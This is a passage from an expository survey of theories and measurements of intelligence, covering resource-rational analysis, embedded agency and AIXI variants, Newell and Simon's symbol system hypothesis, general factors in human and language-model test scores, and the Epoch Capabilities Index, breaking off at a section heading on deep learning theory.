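Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs only for very simple agents. They expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger range of programs, and pointed out that an agent that keeps learning may never settle on a stable best program.

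### Predicting human errors

People also have limited time and memory, and psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain how they think. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) starts from experiments showing that people regularly violate logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. Psychologists explained these errors by proposing mental shortcuts, or heuristics, but they proposed so many that it was often hard to predict which one a person would use in a new situation.

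Resource-rational analysis predicts that people will use the heuristic h with the best balance of results and costs:

h* = argmax (expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort)

This is the same subtraction as in the example of programs A and B. The choice is limited to heuristics that a human brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths assume that evolution and learning have usually found a good heuristic already, so people do not have to solve the equation themselves.

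The method has five steps. A researcher first describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, and then proposes which mental operations are available and how much time or effort each one takes. The researcher then calculates the best way to use those operations and compares the resulting predictions with people's behaviour. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

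Anchoring is one of the errors they set out to explain. When people estimate a number, their answers tend to stay too close to their first guess. Psychologists had usually taken this as a sign of irrationality. But if people improve a guess through small adjustments that each take time, at some point another adjustment is not worth making, and the estimate will still be biased towards the first guess when they stop.

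If this explanation is right, people should adjust less when time costs more relative to errors. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2017), using an estimation task. They controlled what participants knew, varied the costs of time and error separately, and let participants spend as long as they liked on each estimate. In a similar task from the Stanford Computation and Cognition Lab, participants predicted how long people would wait for a bus and could earn bonuses for being fast, accurate or both. Lieder and colleagues concluded that anchoring might reflect a rational use of limited time.

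However, the prediction that people will adjust less when they have a reason to hurry is easy to meet. Almost anyone who cares about the bonus would adjust less, including a person who always stops far too early. To show that people make the best use of their time, an experiment has to compare how much they adjust with the calculated optimum.

Some other experiments have made similar comparisons. In one that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people's planning achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, though it matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In another, people judging whether more dots were moving left or right collected more evidence than was optimal, contrary to the usual complaint that people think too little.

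The most impressive result that Lieder and Griffiths report is the discovery of a heuristic that psychologists had not known about. In the task they describe, people choose between bets and must click to reveal each payoff. A computer calculated that when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest, the best strategy is to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this heuristic on the kind of problem where it is optimal.

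This result matters because the method is otherwise very flexible. A researcher who may revise the assumptions about mental effort after every failure can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are", and they offer the theory as a tool for building models, not as a finished account of the mind. Researchers can use the mathematics to produce hypotheses about how people think, but they need experiments to decide between them.

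### Agents inside their environment

Bounded optimality limits an agent's computing power but keeps the agent separate from its environment. In Russell and Subramanian's equations, the program receives observations and sends out actions, and nothing in the environment can rewrite it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine what happens without this separation.

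"Embedded Agency" compares two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, he can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. AIXI is an agent of this type. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed controller and screen, she is smaller than her world, she can think about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

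It is hard to say what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei can treat the game as a function, try each input in his head and pick the one with the best output. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and she may be able to work out in advance what it will be. She then has to consider what would happen if she did something she knows she will not do. Ordinary probability theory gives no answer, because the probability of a result B given an action A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is 0/0 if she is certain she will not do A.

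Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can go. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of its world. The program searches for a proof that "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, the agent takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

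Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose the agent found a proof of P. Its program would make it take the 5, and it would get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself.

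Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove that P is true if P is provable, then the system can prove P. The agent will therefore find a proof of P if it searches long enough, and it will take the $5.

One remedy is to have the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what each one leads to. But the results of a rare, unpredictable action can differ from those of a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished, but someone who regularly chose to steal would not get the job. An agent that stole once at random and got away with it would wrongly conclude that it could choose to steal without consequences.

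Emmy's size causes a different problem. AIXI learns by shifting belief among a list of possible worlds, and many theorems about agents that learn this way assume realizability, meaning that the true world is on the list. Emmy fails this condition because she cannot store even one complete description of a world that contains her. AIXI also fails if it is part of the world, because its list contains only computable worlds and AIXI is not computable. When the true world is not on the list, an agent can still predict almost as well in the long run as the best hypothesis on the list, but its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may be badly wrong about averages and causes.

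Describing the world sometimes changes it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone trying to draw an accurate map of a road that is still being built. If the builders see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, no map can be right. Players of rock-paper-scissors face a similar problem when each tries to predict the other.

An embedded agent can also change. If Emmy improves her own mind, she needs some assurance that the new version will keep her goals, even if it is much more intelligent than she is. She also has to prevent parts of her mind from working against her. For example, if she creates a subsystem only to make money, it might propose plans that earn a lot but ruin everything else she wants.

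No sensible person would take the $5, but Demski and Garrabrant use this mistake to show that nobody can yet state precisely what people do when they choose correctly. They do not predict that future machines will make it. They object to AIXI because embedded agents face problems that do not arise for AIXI, so an approximation to AIXI would not solve those problems. Their objection is not merely that no computer could run AIXI, since a theory of something impossible can still explain real things.

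### Formal work on embedded agents

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to make it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this modified agent "joint AIXI". Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

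Wyeth and Hutter considered a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward, a pattern that a person would notice almost at once. They proved that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's method of prediction never fully learns this pattern. Again and again, the probability it gives to the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. The original AIXI learns the pattern because it takes its actions as given and predicts only what follows from them.

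They also found a partial fix. Joint AIXI's predictions allow for programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the method eventually learn any computable environment that involves no chance and never stops. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with random events, but they have not settled the question.

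The negative result assumes the worst case, in which an adversary picks Joint AIXI's actions. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that none of its own hypotheses can reproduce, so they could not rely on the actions to follow a pattern it could learn. Joint AIXI itself might never act as the adversary does, so they have shown that its method of prediction can fail, but not that the agent would behave badly in any reasonable environment.

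Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an earlier version called reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Reflective AIXI can therefore consider worlds that contain agents like itself, and its own actions now fall within its hypotheses. But it still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would handle improving itself.

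In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues extend this approach to groups of agents. Each agent considers possible universes that contain both itself and its environment, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its own actions can then be evidence of what similar agents will do.

This changes the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that assigns probability p to the other player making the same choice as it does expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, from defecting. Cooperation is better when p is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. For two identical copies p is 1, so both cooperate.

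Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, arguing that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so the link between them should not count as a reason to cooperate. The disagreement is between evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcomes to expect if the agent takes it, and causal decision theory, which considers only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential side for embedded agents. Their theorems show how such agents would behave, but cannot show that evidential reasoning is the rational way to choose.

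The main results again require realizability, which means that each agent's hypotheses must include the universe it is actually in. This is harder to achieve when agents reason about one another. Suppose Ann lists the strategies Bob might follow and works out her best response. If her response is not on Bob's list of strategies for her, he may predict her wrongly. Adding it to his list can change his best response, which may then be missing from her list.

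*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a prediction method without this problem exists. The method covers all computable universes, as well as universes whose agents use the same method. Agents that use it come to predict one another correctly, and each ends up choosing an almost optimal policy according to its own beliefs. The outcome reflects how similar the agents really are only if further conditions hold.

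Demski and Garrabrant asked how much an agent's choice should count as evidence about another agent that is similar but not identical. Meulemans and colleagues propose measuring similarity by how much shorter the description of the two agents' programs is when they are described together instead of separately. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter program than a universe with two unrelated agents, so an agent that prefers simple universes expects some similarity before the agents have learned anything about each other. But program length depends on the reference machine, so the strength of this initial expectation does too, and the initial p could be above or below 5/7.

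Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents are a useful model of AI systems built on language models, because those systems also predict their own actions and what they will observe. The similarity is real, but the theorems assume unlimited computing power, which no such system has. Bounded optimality covers programs that run on limited hardware but, unlike Meulemans and colleagues' theory, treats them as separate from the environment they act on.

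## What do observation and measurement show about intelligence?

Researchers who take the empirical view start with existing systems, such as schoolchildren, dogs and chess programs. They do not need a theory of a perfect agent, but they need some way to recognise intelligence and must work out what causes the patterns they find.

### Programs as organisms

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) made an early case for studying AI empirically. They called the programmed machine "the organism we study" and regarded each new program as an experiment whose results come from watching it run.

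Newell and Simon argued that people can still make discoveries about programs they designed, because they know a program's rules but often not what those rules will lead to. For most practical problems, designers could not use a theorem to work out how hard the problem was for a given program, so they had to run it. For example, someone might write a theorem prover hoping it will avoid searching through too many possibilities, and learn only from a few runs that it does not. Altair starts from the same difficulty of knowing what rules will lead to, but takes it as a reason for more theory.

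Newell and Simon thought programs were easier to study because they were designed. A researcher can inspect a program's structure and connect it to the program's behaviour, and so may learn as much from a few runs as from a large sample.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hoped to find what they called laws of qualitative structure, which are short, general statements that guide what scientists look for. Their examples included the cell doctrine, that all living things are made of cells, and the germ theory of disease. Many diseases aren't caused by germs, but the germ theory transformed medicine because it led doctors to look for them.

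### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon's main proposal for such a law concerns physical symbol systems. A symbol, in their sense, is a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, called an expression. The system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. In a route planner, for example, the stored name of a town lets the program find the list of roads that leave the town. An expression can also designate a process, and the system interprets the expression by carrying out that process.

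The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon defined symbol systems carefully but intelligence only loosely. They wrote that we measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite variations and difficulties in its environment. Legg and Hutter turned a very similar summary into an equation, but Newell and Simon used theirs only to identify the phenomenon before asking what produces it. They insisted that their hypothesis about symbol systems was not a theorem and could be false.

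Their evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence came from programs. Early chess programs could do little more than play legal moves with some sign of purpose, but within ten or fifteen years, later ones were competing with serious amateurs. Other programs handled language, interpreted visual scenes or wrote programs. The evidence that symbol systems are necessary came from psychology. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote programs that worked the same way. Many of the ideas in the General Problem Solver, an early program that separated general methods from knowledge of a particular task, came from these recordings.

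Newell and Simon also counted the lack of competing hypotheses as evidence. Behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had theories of the mind, but neither group had shown that the mechanisms it proposed could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

A single generally intelligent system that was not a symbol system would refute the claim that symbols are necessary for general intelligence. The claim that they are sufficient is much harder to refute. Someone can always blame a program's failure on its size or organisation, so only a long series of failures would count heavily against the claim.

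### The heuristic search hypothesis

Newell and Simon's other proposed law is that symbol systems solve problems by generating a possible solution, testing it, and modifying it until it passes. A program could try to solve AX + B = CX + D by testing random numbers, but it would do much better to compare the equation with the target form, X = something, and remove the differences one at a time. It would subtract CX and then B from both sides, then divide by A − C.

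Most problems offer less guidance, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If every chess position allowed 30 moves, there would be 30⁶, or 729 million, possible sequences of six moves. Heuristics direct the search towards promising options. Newell and Simon reported that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Experiments suggested that masters rely instead on recognising perhaps 50,000 patterns. So the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and a system that knows enough may search very little.

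They also concluded that brute-force search was not a promising way to play good chess, though they knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching an enormous number of positions. Their observations of grandmasters were still correct, but they were a poor guide to what faster computers could do.

### After neural networks

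The argument from a lack of competitors no longer holds, because neural networks are now a competitor. Nobody writes a language model's expressions or decides what they stand for, yet after training it can hold a conversation, write programs and solve mathematical problems.

Language models run on digital computers, which are symbol systems, but that is not enough to defend the physical symbol system hypothesis. Newell and Simon wrote that the hypothesis goes far beyond the fact that a universal computer can carry out any computation someone can specify. They meant that the intelligent system itself works by manipulating symbols. A defender could reply that training may have produced symbols inside the network, because Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol requires only a pattern that gives the system access to an object. Researchers would have to look inside networks to settle this.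 But if almost any useful pattern in a network counts as a symbol, the hypothesis rules out very little.

The hypothesis has done badly as advice on how to build intelligent machines, since the most general systems so far came from training neural networks, not from writing symbolic programs. Heuristic search has done better. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, searched through possible moves and used neural networks to decide which ones to consider. Newell and Simon had suggested that recognising patterns could replace much of the search, and neural networks turned out to be very good at recognising patterns.

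Their idea of the machine as an organism has also lasted. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field called "machine behaviour" to study how AI systems behave, much as biologists study animals. Some researchers have gone further and analysed AI systems with statistical methods that psychologists developed for people.

### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists describe this with correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 among a wide range of human mental tests. When all the correlations in a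 set are positive, psychologists call the pattern a "positive manifold".

Spearman proposed that one factor, g, could account for the pattern. A test's loading is its correlation with this factor. If two tests have only this factor in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose that a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a puzzle test 0.6. The predicted correlations are:

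- Vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Vocabulary and puzzles: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Arithmetic and puzzles: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A researcher works in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings. The square of vocabulary's loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, or 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. The shares for the three tests are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, and average about 50 per cent. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50 per cent as the usual figure for people.

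With only three tests, finding a factor proves very little, because three loadings can usually be chosen to match any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes failure possible. If a memory test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each way must give the same product:

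0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

A single factor often doesn't fit real data, even allowing for chance. Psychologists then add narrower factors below g, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge.

The evidence for g, the general factor of intelligence, is strong but limited. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists have found the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different cognitive tests to correlate positively, in many populations, and that the g factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. People's g scores also predict how well they do at school and at work. Critics reply that a single factor hides useful differences between abilities, and that the tests overemphasise analytical reasoning.

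### The same correlations without a single ability

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern of correlations among test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause them. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but exactly the same correlations can arise without such a capacity.

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary and critic of Spearman, proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. In an invented example, the mind has 10,000 elements, and a person's strength in one is independent of their strength in the others. A vocabulary test uses 6,400 elements, an arithmetic test 4,900 and a puzzle test 3,600, each set picked at random. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the elements it uses.

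Since the vocabulary test uses 64 per cent of all the elements, it should use about 64 per cent of the 4,900 in the arithmetic test, or 3,136. If all the elements vary equally from person to person, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of elements in the two tests.

| Pair of tests | One common factor | Elements in common | Correlation from overlap |
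|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3,136 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2,304 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1,764 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 |

The two explanations predict the same correlations, so analysing those correlations cannot favour one over the other. In Thomson's model, a test has a high loading because it uses many elements.

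In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities begin separately but help one another grow. A child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a textbook, and practice with arithmetic may help with puzzles.

A simplified version of their idea shows how this creates correlations. Suppose that children have separate, uncorrelated potentials for vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, which all vary by the same amount. Each ability ends up equal to its own potential plus a fifth of the sum of the other two abilities. Solving the three equations together shows that a child's final vocabulary is proportional to:

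4 × vocabulary potential + arithmetic potential + puzzle potential

The other two abilities follow the same pattern. Every pair of abilities then has a correlation of exactly 0.5, although the potentials were uncorrelated. A factor analysis would find a single factor, g, with a loading of about 0.71 for each test, but nothing in the child corresponds to it. A psychologist who measured only adults would not see the process that produced the factor.

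The explanations make different predictions about change. Suppose some children get extra lessons only in arithmetic. If one underlying ability causes the correlations and the lessons do not change it, the children's vocabulary should not improve. In the mutualism model, it should eventually improve. In Thomson's model, it should improve if the lessons strengthen elements that the vocabulary test also uses. To distinguish between them, researchers need experiments or repeated measurements of the same people as they develop. All these processes may contribute.

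### Other animals

Researchers have reported a general factor in mice, orangutans, dogs and deer. They give many animals of one species several tasks and check whether those that do well on one task tend to do well on the rest. A general factor in other species would show that this pattern does not depend on language or schooling.

These results have the same ambiguity as the human ones, and Krakauer cites a 2017 paper by Burkart and colleagues as extending the debate over correlation and causation to many species. Animal tests have an added difficulty, because a bold or hungry mouse may do better at every task rewarded with food simply by trying harder. This would also produce positive correlations between tasks, so a general factor of boldness could look much like a general factor of intelligence. A researcher could measure boldness and appetite separately and check whether the correlations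 remain after accounting for them.

A general factor among dogs describes how dogs differ from one another, but it does not necessarily explain why apes can solve problems that dogs cannot.

### General factors in language models

Researchers apply the same method to AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and benchmarks as the tests. They use "general intelligence" differently from "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which normally refers to a level of ability, often the human level. In psychology, a general factor is a pattern of differences within a group, so a group of very weak models could show it as clearly as a group of very strong ones. A single model cannot have a general factor on its own, whereas Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives each agent a score without reference to any other.

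Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, removed near-duplicates, and scored the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. Both figures are higher than for people.

Some of the difference may come from the tests. Nine of the 12 were made from parts of one large benchmark, MMLU, and none involved spatial reasoning. Many were also much longer than human tests, which makes scores more reliable and so raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

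The structure below the general factor did not match the human one. Ilić and Gignac had predicted four narrower factors, but fitting that structure gave impossible results, including negative variances. A single factor did not fit well either. They settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for reading and knowledge, with three adjustments for pairs of very similar tests. Because they chose this structure to fit the data, it needs to be confirmed on a new set of models. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it reflected intelligence or just achievement, meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training.

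A later study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found something similar with different benchmarks. In a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, and proposes a new set of more basic cognitive tasks.

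### Does the factor weaken in newer models?

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. This figure is not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66 per cent, because a principal component also captures some of the variation peculiar to each test. In the example with vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, the factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variation, but the first component accounts for about 66 per cent.

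Krakauer argues that this general factor peaked and then weakened as developers began to build models specialised for reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next few months, and 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. But these groups contain only eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional. Newer models also scored close to full marks on some benchmarks. When most scores are near the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental, which lowers correlations even if the models have not become more specialised. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single group, the first component always captured more than 90 per cent of the variation.

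Krakauer also argues for specialisation from the correlations that remained after he removed the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. The arithmetic alone would produce an average close to this. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves five numbers that add up to nearly zero for each model. If one is high, the others must be low on average. Five numbers that vary equally and always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

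Scores on competition mathematics and advanced science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53). Arithmetic and advanced science were negatively correlated (−0.80). This suggests that there are at least two groups of skills, though a sample of 19 models is too small to be sure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the common pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index makes it possible to compare old and new models even though developers rarely test them on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks become too easy, and new ones are too hard for old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Its data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

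Their solution comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams. They assume that a model's expected score depends on its capability C, the difficulty D of the benchmark, and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 per cent on it. If the benchmark's slope (α) is steep, a small gain in capability makes a large difference to the score. Epoch AI estimates all the C, D and α values together from the benchmark results, without using a model's size, developer or release date. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

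Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

The formula assumes that capability is a single number. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but they assumed it to see how well the simplest method would work. It worked fairly well, accounting on average for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. They also compared capability with a model's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model usually fails. Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is useful evidence because time horizons come from a separate project,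 but both measures rise steadily with each generation of models, so some agreement was likely anyway.

The formula's errors had a pattern. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a very specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field.

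Like universal intelligence, the ECI combines performance on many tasks into one number. Its rankings depend on the choice of benchmarks, as those of universal intelligence depend on the choice of reference machine. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, widely used and economically valuable, and its *Overview* of the index included 41. But unlike universal intelligence, the ECI can be compared with new results, and Epoch AI can revise the list of benchmarks or the formula if the index predicts badly.

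### What causes the common factor?

A general factor among language models could come from a general ability or from the way companies make them. A well-funded school may have both a good orchestra and a good football team, though nobody would attribute both to a single talent. Similarly, a company with more money can afford larger networks, more text and more training on every kind of problem.

Release date might produce the correlations, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer estimated each benchmark's trend over time and compared each model's score with the score expected for its date. After this adjustment, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. So date explains part of the pattern but not most of it. Date is even less likely to explain Ilić and Gignac's results, because half of the 2,415 models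 from which they drew their final sample had been submitted within about five months.

Size is a stronger candidate. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general ability and its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Across 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he removed the effect of size.

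Kearns also fitted a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence scores. For this model, he transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped relationship between ability and test results. In place of the dominant factor, which had accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, he found two large factors with 41 and 36 per cent. The transformation, not size, seems to have split the factor, because the transformed scores gave nearly the same division, 41 and 37 per cent, when he left size out. How general the general factor looks can therefore depend on how researchers scale the scores.

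A larger network might do better on every test because its size gives it more general ability. Removing the effect of size would then also remove much of the effect of general ability. The remaining correlation of 0.48 shows that size does not fully explain the original correlation of 0.64, but the drop does not show that the rest was spurious.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and the same collection may help with history, programming and arithmetic at once. This resembles Thomson's model, with pieces of training text in place of mental elements. The choice of models also affects the correlations. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that including models from a wide range of dates pushes such figures up, since a model from 2019 will come last on almost any test.

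Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate. Models get better at all of them together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each ability.

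Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half of the variation, much less than in Krakauer's five benchmarks, perhaps because Epoch's tests were more varied. A much weaker second component separated models that were good at long tasks on a computer, but worse at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite strengths. Claude models scored highest on this component, so the article calls it "Claudiness". It is only borderline significant, but it fits with Anthropic's focus on programming and slightly favours the contingent world, because if one ability governed everything, that focus should have made Claude exceptional at mathematics too.

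One test proposed in the article is to find an unusual task that no developer has trained for and check whether models with high general scores do well on it. But outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

A more direct test would be to train several copies of the same network, give some of them extra practice in programming alone, and then test them all on history and geometry. If the extra practice also improved performance in those subjects, the contingent explanation would be harder to defend. Psychologists cannot run this experiment on people with the same control, because they cannot start with identical children or choose everything the children read.

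## Can experiments on neural networks yield mathematical laws?

Benchmark scores describe language models after training, but researchers also measure networks during training. Some of the patterns they find are regular enough to write as equations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that these patterns are the beginnings of a mathematical theory of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The paper calls this theory learning mechanics.

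On their account, theorists' goals have changed. Earlier theorists mostly tried to prove what was possible, such as which functions a network can represent or how many examples a learner needs before it is sure to do well on new ones. But large networks learn much better than these proofs guarantee, so the proofs don't explain why the networks work. Many theorists now start with a measurement from real networks, look for an equation that describes it, and test the equation on other networks. They care more about predicting the typical case accurately than about proving a limit for the worst case.

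Learning mechanics uses a great deal of mathematics but does not begin with a definition of intelligence. It studies neural networks, which are already exactly specified. A researcher knows a network's structure, its data, the error it is supposed to reduce and the rule that adjusts its parameters, and can record every parameter at every step. Prediction is hard because billions of parameters interact, but Simon and colleagues think that experiments on networks are unusually easy to run and unusually informative.

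### Five lines of evidence

Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The smallest version has two weights and multiplies its input by their product, p. Suppose it is trained to multiply by s. If the weights start out small and equal, and training adjusts them continuously, p grows at the rate 2p(s − p). It grows slowly at first, then faster, then levels off as it approaches s. Starting from 0.001, p reaches half of s in about 3.5 units of time if s is 1, but in about 1.3 if s is 3. A larger network of this kind therefore learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

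A second source of evidence is the study of imaginary networks with infinitely many units in each layer. Such a network behaves in one of two ways, depending on how its designer scales its output. In "lazy" training, each weight barely moves and the network keeps the internal features it started with, while in "rich" training it develops new ones. Finite networks show the same two kinds of behaviour, just as real gases are described well by the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles.

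The third line of evidence consists of simple laws that experimenters found by measurement, such as the edge of stability and the scaling laws described below.

Simon and colleagues also point to progress in understanding hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists found a way to set up networks so that the best step size stays nearly the same at different widths. Engineers can then find good settings on a small network and use them on a large one.

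Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with quite different structures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of models trained on images, although this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

This evidence is uneven. The solvable networks leave out features that make real ones powerful, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified theory connects the special cases. The work on step sizes is the most persuasive, because engineers can use it to make a choice that would otherwise require many trials.

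Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the finished theory. It should be fundamental (derived from the basic rules of training), mathematical and predictive. It should be comprehensive, covering a network's training, internal representations and final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and "humble", with clearly stated limits.

Three of Carnap's four criteria for a good explication match items on this list. A mathematical theory is exact, a predictive and useful one is fruitful, and an intuitive one is likely to be simple. The list omits the fourth, similarity to the original concept, but Simon and colleagues have no reason to require it because they are not trying to replace the everyday concept of intelligence.

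### The edge of stability

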